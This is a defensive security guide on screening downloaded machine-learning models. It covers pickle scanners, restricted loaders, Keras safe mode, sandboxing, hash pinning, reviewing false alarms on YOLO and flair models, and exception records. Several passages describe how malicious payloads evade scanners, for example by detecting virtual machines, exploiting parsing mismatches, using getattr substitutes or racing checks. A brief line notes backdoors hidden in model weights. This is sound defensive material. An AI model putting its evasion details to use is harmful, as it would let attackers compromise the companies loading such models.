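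PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, or 79.8%. The difference from weights-only loading lies in five libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

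PickleBall helps greatly with flair and PyAnnote but still blocks most YOLO models, often because the files refer to the library's classes by inconsistent names. It does worse than PyTorch's default with MeloTTS because two of the models load another pickle during use. For most libraries, it offers no advantage in this test.

PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to generate a policy, but somebody has to supply the library's source code and the name of the model class. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests because this work doesn't scale to a hub with millions of models. PickleBall is more practical for a company that uses three or four libraries.

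None of the malicious models targeted PickleBall itself. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm, although they know of no such attack.

Fickling can also work as a restricted loader. After a program activates it once, Fickling checks each pickle against its machine-learning allowlist before Python loads it. This is useful for plain pickle files that a program opens without PyTorch. Because Fickling's false-positive rate has varied widely between tests, a company should try it on its own models before enforcing it.

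### Keras safe mode

Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, is meant to keep a model's Python code from loading. It has little downside, but its history shows how hard it is to restrict a format that can describe almost any Python object.

Keras responded to the first flaw Digregorio and colleagues reported by limiting models to a few trusted modules, mainly its own. After the researchers found ways to misuse Keras's own functions, the next fix accepted only the kinds of object Keras is designed to save and blocked several internal functions by name.

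When the researchers reported that safe mode had no effect on older H5 files, Google's security team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that its developers commit to defending, so they treat any way through it as a vulnerability. The team added that it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who did fix the flaw.

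The two responses are compatible. The Keras developers may go on fixing individual flaws, but users cannot be sure that safe mode will withstand a determined attacker. Companies should leave safe mode on and still treat an untrusted Keras model as code. It is safer to load only the weights into a model defined in the company's own reviewed code.

### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage a payload can do, but doesn't stop it from running. An isolated machine has no connection to the internet or the company's network, so a payload can't send data out, download more code or attack other computers. The machine also has no passwords, keys or private data to steal. The company deletes it after each model so that nothing remains to affect the next one.

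Cloud machines often get credentials automatically from a service on the local network, which makes those credentials easy to overlook. SC Media's *Google Cloud Vertex AI SDK flaw allowed model hijacking and code execution* describes an attack in which a malicious model could steal access tokens from such a service inside Google's own systems. The tokens could have given access to other models. Isolating a machine therefore requires blocking that service as well as removing stored keys.

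PyTorch warns that its distributed computing features accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work they receive without checks. If the isolated machine can reach a training cluster that uses these features, a payload can run code on the cluster too.

PyTorch suggests either containers or virtual machines. Containers start faster and use less memory, but they share the host computer's kernel (the core of its operating system), so a flaw in the kernel may let a payload escape. For files from strangers, a virtual machine is worth the slower start and extra memory.

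An uneventful run in isolation doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Pradhan and colleagues tested payloads that check for signs of a virtual machine and stay inactive if they find any. Such a payload would run once the model reached an ordinary computer. In one version, only one scanner in ten detected the attack.

Production systems therefore need limits too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, security executive Jeremy Powell recommended controls on outgoing traffic, separation of networks and careful handling of credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. A computer that only answers requests with a model rarely needs to contact the internet, so blocking its outgoing connections often causes little disruption. But isolation can't protect information that users give the model, and PyTorch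 advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model even in a sandbox.

### Signatures and pinned hashes

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool for signing models. The tool hashes the files in a model's folder and signs a list of the hashes, so the signature can cover settings and Python code as well as weights. The signer can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a service that links the signature to an identity, such as an email account, and records the signature in a public log.

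A valid signature shows who signed a model but doesn't show that the model is safe. The criminals who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed their files under their own identity, and the signature would have been valid. A company's verification tool must therefore check that the signer is the one the company expects, such as OpenAI. Even then, the check will accept a malicious model if somebody has stolen the publisher's key or tampered with the files before the publisher signed them.

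Pinning files by their hashes works without the publisher's help. The company keeps the files that passed the gate in an internal registry and lets its computers load nothing else. However, improvements and security fixes no longer arrive automatically, because each new version has to go through the gate.

The flaw that SC Media describes shows why the check should happen when the model is loaded. Google's software could upload a customer's model to storage that an attacker controlled, and the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service loaded it. A scan before the upload would have examined the harmless original. Comparing hashes when the service loaded the model would have exposed the replacement, provided that the expected hash was stored where the attacker couldn't change it. Google fixed the flaw in versions 1.144.0 and 1.148.0 of the software.

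One of the Diffusers flaws involved a similar delay. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker could change a repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the download. Loading from a pinned local copy would have prevented that, but another variant bypassed the check for local copies. Pinning keeps a file from changing, so it also preserves any harmful code already in it.

### A worked intake pipeline

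Suppose a company wants an object-detection model that was built with Ultralytics and is available only as a PyTorch pickle. It could combine the controls like this:

| Stage | What happens | If the scanner misses a payload |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer names the repository and the exact version | Nothing has opened the file |
| Download | An intake service, the only system allowed to contact the hub, fetches the files, records their hashes and verifies any signature | The file is in storage, where nothing opens it |
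| **Scan** | An up-to-date scanner examines the files; an alarm or an error blocks them | The payload reaches the next stage |
| Convert | A disposable machine loads the pickle and saves the weights as safetensors | The payload may run, but without a network or credentials |
| Check the output | Another machine opens the new file with the official library and checks its contents | The pickle and its payload stay behind |
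| Review the rest | A reviewer reads the settings, Python code and list of required packages | The reviewer may find code that the scanner doesn't examine |
| Register | The company stores the approved files and signs the list of their hashes | Nobody can replace the files unnoticed |
| Load | Production computers check the signature and hashes, then load the model with few permissions and no outgoing connections | Any remaining harmful code can reach very little |

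The conversion is the hardest stage for this model, because weights-only loading blocked all 51 YOLOv11 models in the test by Kellas and colleagues. The reviewer can add the necessary imports to the allowlist one at a time or try PickleBall. If neither works, the company could load the pickle without restrictions on the disposable machine. That goes against PyTorch's advice and relies entirely on the isolation, so rejecting the model may be the better choice.

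The scan is still worthwhile even though conversion wouldn't carry a payload into the new file, because any payload the scan catches has no chance to escape from the disposable machine. An alarm also provides information that conversion would hide. If a publisher has put malicious code in a pickle, the company shouldn't trust the weights either.

What still protects the company depends on what the scanner missed:

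| Missed by the scanner | What still helps |
|---|---|
| A dangerous function that is not on the denylist | Restricted loading refuses it; otherwise the payload runs only on the disposable machine |
| A pickle hidden by a parsing mismatch | Only the new safetensors file leaves the disposable machine |
| A second model that the file downloads | Neither the disposable machine nor production can contact the hub |
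| A package that replaces a trusted class | The company installs only reviewed packages |
| An unknown flaw in PyTorch's loader | The pickle is opened only on the disposable machine |
| Harmful code beside the weights | The reviewer may find it; production limits the damage |
| A backdoor in the weights | Only the limits on what the model can do in production |

Checking a signature or hash can show that a model hasn't changed since it was signed or hashed, but not whether it already had a backdoor. The company can reduce the harm from a backdoor by limiting what the model can control. A hidden trigger could let an intruder in if the object detector can unlock a door, but may only cause some bad suggestions if the detector just suggests which photographs a person should look at.

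## Deciding whether an alarm is false

When a gate blocks a flagged model, a reviewer has to decide whether to release it. JFrog, a vendor writing about rival scanners, judged more than 96% of the "unsafe" labels from pickle scanning on Hugging Face to be false, so the reviewer will usually release the model. Each file still has to be checked, because a malicious model can trigger the same alarm as a harmless one.

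### Why harmless models trigger alarms

A harmless model can fail an allowlist check because it uses a class that nobody has added to the list. PyTorch's restricted loader accepts ordinary dictionaries of weights. It refuses complete saved models and needs explicit approval for NumPy arrays, according to *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default*, PyTorch's notice announcing the new default. Kellas and colleagues found that many of the unlisted imports in popular repositories came from NumPy and Transformers. The affected repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

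Harmless files can also contain imports that their library no longer seems to need. Some libraries let users store training details, such as paths to output files, in the finished model. One PyAnnote model referenced a class that the current library keeps only as an empty stub for compatibility with old files. Some YOLO files contain shortened names, such as `models.common.Conv` instead of `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. A reviewer should be careful with these, because a module called `models` could also be an attacker's file placed beside the model.

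Scanners raise false alarms on Keras models when they flag every Lambda layer without checking the code inside. JFrog notes that many models use these layers legitimately, for performance or flexibility.

The `getattr` alarms in YOLO models occur because some of the files store a reference to a method, which is a function that belongs to a class. Before version 4 of the pickle format, the GLOBAL opcode could name a class but not a method inside it. Storchaka (2015), in *Serializing more "lookupable" objects*, changed Python to save such a method as a call to `getattr`, with the class and the method's name as arguments. PyTorch still writes version 2 by default, so a programmer can produce a file that calls `getattr` without using `getattr` in their own code. Ultralytics confirms that some of its YOLO11 and YOLOv8 models contain such references, including models that outline objects or estimate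 people's poses.

### When people stop reading warnings

In March 2025 JFrog counted over 28,000 models marked "suspicious" on Hugging Face, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog concluded that so many warnings lead users to ignore the label. JFrog sells a scanner that competes with Protect AI's, but Protect AI's own totals are on a similar scale. Digregorio and colleagues cite 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, or nearly seven issues for each flagged model.

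Liu and colleagues predict the same problem, a "cry wolf" effect, for Hugging Face's import lists. Neither they nor JFrog measured how users behave, so nobody knows how strong the effect is. It is plausible, though, and would help attackers. The malicious Lambda layer in JFrog's example got only a "suspicious" label, the same as thousands of harmless models. A company can reduce the problem by having one reviewer clear a model for everybody, so that each engineer sees fewer warnings.

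### Three verdicts that people call "false positive"

Reviewers often write "false positive" for three different conclusions:

| Verdict | What the reviewer concluded | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner error | The scanner reported something that is not in the file | Report the error to the scanner's developers and check the file with another tool |
| Harmless code | The scanner described the file correctly, but the code does no harm | Release this file and keep the scanner's rule |
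| Accepted risk | The code could do harm, and the organisation wants to use the model anyway | Get approval from somebody responsible for the systems at risk, and limit what the model can reach |

Two of these cases occurred when Digregorio and colleagues tested scanners on a Lambda layer that did nothing. JFrog's scanner reported malicious code that wasn't there, which was a scanner error. Protect AI's scanner correctly warned that the model contained a Lambda layer, so the right verdict on that alarm was "harmless code".

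If the scanner misread one part of a file, it may have misread others, so the absence of further findings is weaker evidence than usual that the rest of the file is safe.

Only the verdict "accepted risk" lets a known danger through. NVIDIA accepted such a risk when it postponed fixing one of the ways NeMo could load an unsafe pickle. According to Liu and colleagues, NVIDIA entered the problem in a risk registry approved by management and planned to reconsider it after a year. If NVIDIA had called the researchers' report a false positive, nobody would have had a reason to look at it again.

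### How to review a flagged model

1. Compare the file's hash with the one in the gate's log, and check that the repository belongs to the publisher the engineer had in mind.
2. Read the whole finding and the full list of imports without loading the file, using `pickletools` or Fickling.
3. Look up each import in the source code of the library that made the model. Use the version that was current when the publisher saved the file, since later versions may have moved or removed classes.
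4. Check the arguments of every call. An import that the file never calls needs less attention, although fetching it still runs any startup code in its module.
5. Look for a safetensors version from the same publisher. A busy reviewer can do this first, because a suitable safetensors file may make the pickle unnecessary.
6. If only the pickle will do, convert or load it on an isolated machine.
7. Record the verdict and the reasons for it.

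In an advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps publicise software flaws, Metcalf, Sarvepalli and Hatleback likewise recommend running untrusted models in sandboxes. They also advise analysing a file both statically and dynamically to confirm that it does only what the data processing requires.

How long steps 3 and 4 take depends on the library. The harmless models that Kellas and colleagues collected show how much there is to look up:

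| Library | Models | Different imports named | Imports called |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence_transformers | 76 | 5 | 2 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 28 | 4 |
| flair | 18 | 34 | 6 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 63 | 11 |

The 51 YOLOv11 models together contained only 63 imports, so a reviewer who keeps notes on the imports in the first few models can check later models much faster. The reviewer still needs to check the arguments each time, because an attacker can pass new arguments to a familiar function.

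### A YOLO model that calls getattr

Suppose an engineer asks for `person_yolov8s-seg.pt`, a model that outlines people in pictures. It comes from a Hugging Face repository named `Bingsu/adetailer`.

The reviewer first has to find out which version of the repository the engineer downloaded. Protect AI's *Bingsu / adetailer* rated one version "Safe" and another "Unsafe" on the same day in November 2024, and rated a third "Suspicious" in March 2025. The version rated "Safe" had no segmentation models, which outline objects. A search for the repository by name could have returned any of these ratings, so the reviewer should match the file by its hash.

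The finding itself doesn't help much. Palo Alto Networks' *Bingsu / adetailer* lists two codes with one-line descriptions that warn of suspicious and arbitrary code execution when the model loads. Neither description includes a function name or an argument.

The import list is more useful. Hugging Face's *ObjectAwareModel.pt* lists 26 imports for a similar YOLO segmentation model. Most are PyTorch and Ultralytics classes, and only `getattr` needs explaining. Another import begins with `ultralytics.yolo`, a module that newer releases no longer have, so the reviewer would need an older release to find that class.

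To judge the `getattr` call, the reviewer needs its arguments. In JFrog's example of a false alarm, the call was `getattr(Detect, 'forward')`. JFrog's *PyTorch model using getattr maliciously* recommends four checks, which this call passes if the import list shows that `Detect` comes from Ultralytics:

| Check | Result for this call |
|---|---|
| What are the arguments? | The class `Detect` and the text "forward" |
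| Where does the call occur, and why? | In the model's definition, where it restores a reference to a method |
| Does the object come from a trusted module? | Yes, `Detect` is a class in the Ultralytics library |
| Is the fetched item expected and safe? | Yes, `forward` computes the model's predictions |

Ultralytics' current source code supports the last two answers. It defines `Detect` as the part of the model that predicts boxes and classes, and the class for segmentation models builds on it.

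The reviewer must repeat these checks for every `getattr` call in the file, because the same file can contain both harmless and harmful calls. If every call passes and nothing else in the file looks wrong, the verdict is "harmless code", for this file only. If a company instead removed `getattr` from its scanner's denylist, the scanner would also let through files that use it to fetch a function for running commands.

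None of the three versions that Protect AI scanned included a safetensors file, so the company would have to convert the pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's restricted loader refused every YOLOv11 model they tried, but conversion has since become easier. In 2026 Ultralytics added a setting, `ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD`, that uses the restricted loader with an automatically generated list of PyTorch and Ultralytics classes. Two versions later, Ultralytics changed the setting to allow only approved uses of `getattr`.

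The setting is off by default and needs PyTorch 2.6 or later. With an older PyTorch, the library falls back to standard loading, according to Ultralytics' *New Release* for version 8.4.126. A reviewer who turned the setting on without checking the PyTorch version could therefore run the payload while believing the loader would block it.

Future YOLO files should cause fewer refusals. Ultralytics' *New Release* for version 8.4.95 reports that new training checkpoints leave out some training-only objects that the restricted loader may reject. Files already published will keep these objects until someone saves them again.

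### The flair model that researchers cleared by hand

The alarm on `ner-english-fast`, flair's model for finding names in English text, is harder to judge. Hugging Face's scanner highlighted several imports as suspicious, so a reviewer could not dismiss the alarm by checking a single call.

Kellas and colleagues cleared the flagged model by comparing its operations with flair's source code. The model's documentation tells users to load it through flair's `SequenceTagger` class, so that class is a sensible place to start. A reviewer can list the parts of a `SequenceTagger` object, then the parts of those parts, and cross off each import that these parts explain.

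Some imports will probably remain unexplained. When PickleBall automated much the same method for 18 flair models, it had to substitute 17 placeholders for imports it could not derive from the class definitions. In 12 of the models, the missing imports belonged to training details that the model doesn't need to make predictions. The reviewer should therefore also read flair's training code before treating a leftover import as a sign of an attack.

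The scanner had read the file correctly, so the researchers' verdict was in effect "harmless code". A company needs to do this work only once for each version of a file, as long as other teams can find the result.

### Why a familiar name is weak evidence

A reviewer needs more than a model's popularity or a well-known publisher's name to justify releasing it, even when time is short. Popularity is some evidence that a model is safe, since a widely used file has had more chances to cause visible trouble. But most people who download a model never inspect it, and attackers can inflate the download count, as they apparently did for the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter.

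Even a genuine, popular project can be unsafe. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) describes five flaws in YOLOv7's code that could each let an attacker run code. Most came from unnecessary use of functions such as `eval` and `os.system`. If a reviewer compares a file with its library and finds a match, the import is expected, but the library's own code may still be dangerous.

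A trusted organisation can have an untrustworthy insider. PyTorch cites the case of a ByteDance intern who attacked the training of large models by putting malicious code into saved checkpoints. A checkpoint from a colleague may therefore need the same checks as one from a stranger.

Publishers sometimes try to reassure users on the model's page. The publisher of *Bingsu/adetailer* on Hugging Face, for example, explains that scanners classify segmentation models as unsafe because of `getattr`. The publisher adds that the official Ultralytics library created all the files, "so it's okay to use files downloaded from a trusted source". The explanation is probably correct, and it helps the reviewer know where to look. But an attacker could write the same note, and the reviewer can't use it to check whether anyone has altered the files since.

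Kellas and colleagues faced this problem when they assembled their harmless models. They chose popular ones but acknowledged that some could still be malicious, so they also checked scanner results and investigated unexpected imports by hand.

### Who decides, and what to do when nobody can tell

The engineer who asked for the model often knows the library best and can help explain an import. But they also want the model, usually soon, so they should not be the only person to clear it. A security reviewer who can read Python and understands pickle should decide whether an alarm is a scanner error or harmless code.

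Accepting a risk is a different decision from judging whether an alarm is false. The reviewer can describe what the code could do, but the person responsible for the exposed data and systems should decide whether the model is worth the risk. If the model could reach customer records, for example, the person responsible for those records should decide.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the code is harmful, for example because the file calls a function whose source code isn't available or passes arguments that nobody can interpret. The model should then stay blocked, because failing to find a harmful purpose doesn't show that the code is harmless, and neither does running it in an isolated environment without incident.

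The company should set a time limit for the review so that the engineer doesn't wait indefinitely. When the time runs out, the reviewer can ask the publisher for a safetensors version or suggest a different model. If the company still wants the original file, the reviewer should send the request to the person who can accept the risk and state plainly that the file may be malicious.

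## Recording exceptions so that the gate stays on

When a reviewer clears a flagged model, the gate has to admit that file and keep blocking other flagged models. The company can do this with an exception, a recorded decision to let a flagged model through under stated conditions. Without a procedure for exceptions, the quickest way to unblock one model is to weaken the check for all of them.

### How a gate ends up switched off

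Suppose a gate blocks a harmless YOLO model on the afternoon before a release. No reviewer is free, so an engineer sets the gate to warn-only, where it reports findings but doesn't block anything, and the release goes ahead. The engineer means to change the setting back, but nothing breaks and other work comes up. When a malicious model arrives months later, the gate logs a warning that nobody reads, and the loader opens the file.

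The change takes little effort. Customers of Palo Alto Networks can make a rule non-blocking. Harness' *ModelScan Step Configuration* describes a commercial pipeline step that runs ModelScan and has a setting for the severity at which the pipeline fails. A company that runs ModelScan from its own script only has to ignore exit code 1.

The evidence on how people treat such checks comes from static-analysis tools, which look for mistakes in source code, not from model scanners. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can usually fix the code behind a warning, but an engineer can't repair a third-party model and has to wait for a verdict or pick another file. If anything, this makes a false alarm from a model scanner more frustrating.

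*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues) describes several static-analysis tools that Google tried and largely stopped using, partly because of false positives. FindBugs was the most successful of these, yet in 2014 only 35 developers ran its command-line version, and 20 of them ran it once. The paper also reports that programmers often ignored warnings that didn't stop a build. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that the team behind Google's C++ compiler checks found the same, and so made its new checks errors instead of warnings. A gate that only warns is therefore probably not much more effective than one that is turned off.

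One of Google's C++ checkers was also checking Objective-C files by mistake. The Objective-C programmers hid all of the checker's results instead of reporting the fault, and Google learned of it only after it had stopped letting individuals customise which results they saw. A company that lets each engineer silence the model scanner may likewise never hear about false alarms it could have fixed.

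### Google's 10% limit

Google now limits "effective false positives", which are findings that lead to no useful action by the developer, even if they are correct. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a check that stops a build must have no effective false positives, and a check that comments during code review must stay below 10%. Developers can click "Not useful" beside a comment, and if these clicks pass the 10% limit, Google disables the check until its author improves it.

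A model scanner would fail this test badly, because nearly all of its alarms concern harmless files. Disabling it would still be a mistake. Most of the bugs that Google's checks miss only need to be fixed later, but a single missed payload can let an attacker steal a company's credentials.

Under Google's definition, an alarm that leads an engineer to switch to the publisher's safetensors version is not wasted, even if the pickle was harmless. The message that blocks a model should therefore link to a safer version if one exists. It should also include what the scanner found, who will review it and by when. Clear wording matters because people can misunderstand these messages. For one of Google's checks, 75% of the bug reports came from people who had misread its message.

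### The exception record

A record needs enough detail for a program to enforce it and for someone who wasn't involved to question it later. The record below is for `person_yolov8s-seg.pt`, the YOLO model from the review example, and assumes the reviewer found a single, harmless call to `getattr`. The hash, dates and service are invented.

| Field | Example entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
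| File | SHA-256 hash `9c41…e07b` (a real record holds all 64 characters) | A changed file inherits the approval |
| Scanner and list | ModelScan 0.8.8, with the hash of its settings file | Nobody can tell which denylist produced the result |
| Exact finding | Import of the built-in function `getattr` in `data.pkl`; no other findings | The exception hides findings that nobody has reviewed |
| Verdict | Harmless code | People mistake an accepted risk for a false alarm |
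| Evidence | The only call is `getattr(Detect, 'forward')`, and `Detect` comes from Ultralytics; import list and notes attached | The next reviewer has to start again |
| Scope | This finding in this file, for the photo-sorting service only | Another team loads the model somewhere more sensitive |
| Owner | Lead engineer of the photo-sorting service | Nobody responds when the exception expires |
| Independent approver | A security engineer who doesn't work on the service | The person who wants the model clears it |
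| Compensating controls | PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, `ULTRALYTICS_SAFE_LOAD` on, no outgoing connections, no stored credentials | A mistaken verdict does its full damage |
| Expiry date | 5 March 2027 | The exception outlives the reason for it |
| Events that void it | See below | The company relies on facts that have changed |

Compensating controls are measures that limit the harm if the verdict is wrong. They belong in the record because the approver assumed they were in place when agreeing to the exception.

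These events should void the exception before its expiry date:

- A newer scanner or denylist reports something in the file that the record doesn't mention.
- The scanner's developers fix a flaw that could have hidden part of the file.
- Somebody finds malicious code in another model from the same publisher.
- The service gains access to data or systems that the approver didn't consider.
- A compensating control stops working.

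The gate can detect a new finding by scanning the file again and ignoring only the findings in the record. If the file is unchanged, a new finding means that the scanner, its list or its settings have changed, and somebody should review it. The gate has to read ModelScan's JSON report to compare findings, because the exit code is 1 whether there is one finding or ten. A scan error should never qualify for an exception of this kind, because there is no finding to review.

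The other events require a search through the records, which is easy if the company keeps them as structured data and nearly impossible if approvals are scattered across emails and chat messages. The gate should accept a new or edited record only after a second person has approved the change.

### From one file to a whole rule

The wider an exception, the less often anybody has to renew or repeat it, and the more it lets through:

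| Scope | What else gets through |
|---|---|
| One finding in one file | Nothing, if the verdict was right |
| All findings in one file | Anything dangerous in that file that only a later scanner recognises |
| One repository | Whatever its publisher, or somebody with the publisher's password, uploads next |
| One publisher | The same, for every repository the publisher has |
| One function in all files | Every attack in which that function was the only finding |
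| One severity level | Every attack that the scanner rates at that level |
| The whole gate, in warn-only mode | Everything |

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of scope on suppressions in source code, which are comments that tell the tool Pylint to ignore a kind of warning in a line, a block or a whole file. In 59 cases, a suppression later hid more warnings than it had at first. Whole-file suppressions accounted for 34 of these cases, although they made up about 6% of the suppressions in the newest versions of the ten projects studied. Single-line suppressions made up 55% but accounted for four cases.

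One whole-file suppression hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who edited the file when the extra warnings disappeared was not the person who had added the suppression. Few of these warnings probably mattered for security, since only 39 of the 7,357 suppressions in the wider sample of 46 Python projects concerned security. But a broad exception for a model scanner would hide later warnings in the same way, and an attacker could exploit that.

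The most tempting wide exception is for `getattr`, which caused all of ModelScan's false alarms in Ali and Case's test. Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it in pickle models. These results suggest that a company that silenced alerts for `getattr` would save a lot of work and miss almost no malicious models.

However, the results come from a time when the scanners forbade `getattr`. Some of the wrapper functions that Liu and colleagues found work only with `getattr` or a similar function. The researchers' tool had to use a less familiar substitute because the scanners would have flagged `getattr`. If a company silences alerts for `getattr` everywhere, attackers no longer need the substitute, and ModelScan would miss any file in which `getattr` was the only forbidden name.

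A company with hundreds of YOLO models can reduce the work more safely by approving particular `getattr` arguments. Ultralytics' restricted loading similarly permits only approved uses of `getattr`. ModelScan and picklescan ignore arguments, so the company would need to write a small program with `pickletools` to confirm that every `getattr` call in a flagged file matches one that a reviewer has already approved. Any other call would still go to a reviewer. This program could also misread a file, so it should only sort the scanner's alarms, not replace the scanner.

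### What existing tools support

Protect AI's documentation for ModelScan describes a settings file, but no way to make an exception for a single file or to record an exception's owner and expiry date. A gate could scan one model with a special settings file that allows the flagged function, but that would hide every use of the function in that model. A company that uses ModelScan therefore has to keep its own record of exceptions outside the tool.

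Palo Alto Networks explains that its commercial scanner organizes rules into "security groups", and the user chooses one for each scan. A company can therefore apply stricter rules to outside models than to its own. But making a rule non-blocking affects every model scanned with that group, so it is a policy change rather than an exception for one file. Palo Alto Networks' *Customize Model Scans* also shows a command-line option for blocking on errors, and a company should make sure its pipeline uses it.

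Scanners that look for known vulnerabilities in software packages handle exceptions better. Two examples are Google's OSV-Scanner and Trivy, both of which are open source. Google's *Configuration* and Trivy's *Filtering* describe these options:

| | ModelScan | OSV-Scanner | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exception | One function, in every file scanned with those settings | One vulnerability, in one folder | One vulnerability, in one file or package |
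| Widest exception | All scanners off | Everything in a folder | A vulnerability in all files, or whole severity levels |
| Expiry date | No | Optional | Optional |
| Written reason | No | Optional | Optional |

The expiry dates are optional, and a Trivy exception without one never expires. In OSV-Scanner's example, the line with the expiry date is commented out. Several of Trivy's examples give only "Accept the risk" as the reason, which doesn't show who accepted it or why. A company that copies these formats for its model gate should reject any entry that lacks an expiry date, an owner or a proper reason.

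Trivy also has an option, `--show-suppressed`, that lists the findings it has hidden, with the reason and the file that contains the exception. A model gate could do this by default, so that anyone reading its log can tell "passed" from "passed with an exception".

Trivy also accepts statements in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a way of publishing whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. In Trivy's example, a VEX statement marks a critical flaw in a database library as "not affected" because the vulnerable code never runs. VEX would suit a published flaw in PyTorch or Keras, but not a flagged pickle, because an import such as `getattr` has no vulnerability number. VEX's fixed list of justifications is still a good idea for exception records, because a company can't count and compare free text in the same way.

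### What NIST asks for

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, covers protection against malicious code in control SI-3. The control requires organisations to "address the receipt of false positives" and their possible effect on the availability of the system. It sets no limit on false positives and prescribes no method for handling them, so a written exception process is a reasonable way to meet the requirement, provided the scanner is switched on.

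CA-5 requires a "plan of action and milestones", a document that lists known weaknesses and how the organisation will correct them. The organisation decides how often to update it. A model admitted as an accepted risk belongs in the plan, with a milestone such as replacing the pickle with a safetensors version by June. A model with the verdict "harmless code" needs no entry, because there is no weakness to correct. If reviewers record accepted risks as harmless code, real weaknesses will be missing from the plan.

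NIST also supports separating the approver from the owner. CA-2(1) requires assessors who don't assess their own work, and it allows a small organisation without such people to have independent experts check the results. Under CA-6, a senior official explicitly accepts the risk of operating a system. Neither control was written for individual model files, but a company that already follows them can use the same people for its exceptions.

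### NVIDIA's exception for NeMo

NVIDIA provides a real example of an accepted risk: its decision to postpone closing one of the two unsafe loading routes that Liu and colleagues had reported in NeMo. (It closed the other by restricting which classes joblib could load.)

The decision has several features of a good exception. NVIDIA called the problem valid, gave a reason for the delay, recorded it in a risk registry approved by management and planned to re-evaluate it after one year. Its answer became public in 2025, so the re-evaluation is due by the end of 2026.

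The arrangement helps NeMo's users less. They bear the risk, but NVIDIA's internal registry doesn't protect their computers or notify them when NVIDIA's position changes. A year is also a long time to leave a published attack route open. A company that uses NeMo should write its own exception for this flaw, with its own controls, such as loading only reviewed files and blocking outgoing connections. It can set the exception to expire on the date of NVIDIA's re-evaluation and then ask NVIDIA for the outcome.

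### How much work exceptions create

Expiry dates create work, and a company that underestimates it will end up with a queue. Suppose reviewers grant 40 new exceptions a month. At ModelScan's false-positive rate of 6.3%, that corresponds to about 630 harmless pickle models a month, so this is a large company. Each exception lasts three months, and the company renews half of them when they expire:

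*approvals this month = 40 + ½ × approvals three months ago*

| Period | New exceptions a month | Renewals a month | Approvals a month | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Months 4 to 6 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Months 7 to 9 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 210 |
| Months 10 to 12 | 40 | 35 | 75 | 225 |
| Long run | 40 | 40 | 80 | 240 |

The number of monthly approvals eventually levels off at 80, the point where it equals 40 plus half of itself. Each exception stays open for three months, so 240 are open at any time. A company that hired reviewers based on the first three months would have about half the staff it needed a year later.

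Without expiry dates, there would be only 40 approvals a month, but 480 exceptions would be open after one year and 960 after two. Code suppressions build up similarly. Hu and colleagues found that suppressions generally increased as projects went on, and that some had been in place for more than eight years. In the ten projects they examined closely, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning.

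Giving exceptions a longer life saves work but leaves more unneeded ones open. The next table assumes that half of the models go out of use every three months, at a steady rate, and that the company renews an exception only if the model is still in use. About 173 models with exceptions would then be in use at any time.

| Life of an exception | Renewed at expiry | Approvals a month | Open | Open but no longer needed |
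|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 194 | 194 | 21 |
| 3 months | 50% | 80 | 240 | 67 |
| 6 months | 25% | 53 | 320 | 147 |
| 12 months | 6% | 43 | 512 | 339 |

Monthly expiry would require too many approvals, and yearly expiry would leave two-thirds of the open exceptions covering models that nobody uses. The company can instead set different periods for different kinds of exception. A "harmless code" verdict on a file with a fixed hash can reasonably last a year, because the file can't change and the voiding events cover most changes elsewhere. An accepted risk should expire sooner. If 30 of the 40 new exceptions were for harmless code and lasted a year, and the other ten lasted three months, approvals would fall from 80 a month to 52.

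Renewing an exception should be quicker than the first review but should still require some checking. A program can check whether anything still loads the model, whether the newest scanner finds anything else in the file, and whether the publisher now offers safetensors. The approver then only has to read the results and confirm that the controls still work.

The company also has to decide what happens when an exception expires while a service depends on the model. If the gate refused to load the model after a routine restart at night, it would cause an outage, and somebody would switch the gate off. It is better to warn the owner two or three weeks ahead and block new deployments at expiry, while allowing restarts for a short, fixed period. If the exception ends because somebody suspects malicious code, the gate should block the model at once.

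### An emergency bypass that ends by itself

Sometimes staff can't wait for a reviewer to clear a blocked model. The alarm may come in at night, while a customer-facing service is down and needs the model. If the company has no official bypass, staff will create their own, probably by changing the gate's settings in a way that affects every model.

An official bypass can be much narrower. It should name one file by its hash, one service and a time limit, such as 24 hours. The engineer who needs the model can request the bypass, but a manager on call has to grant it, and the gate should notify the security team immediately. A reviewer examines the file on the next working day. If the file turns out to be malicious, the company already knows which computers to isolate.

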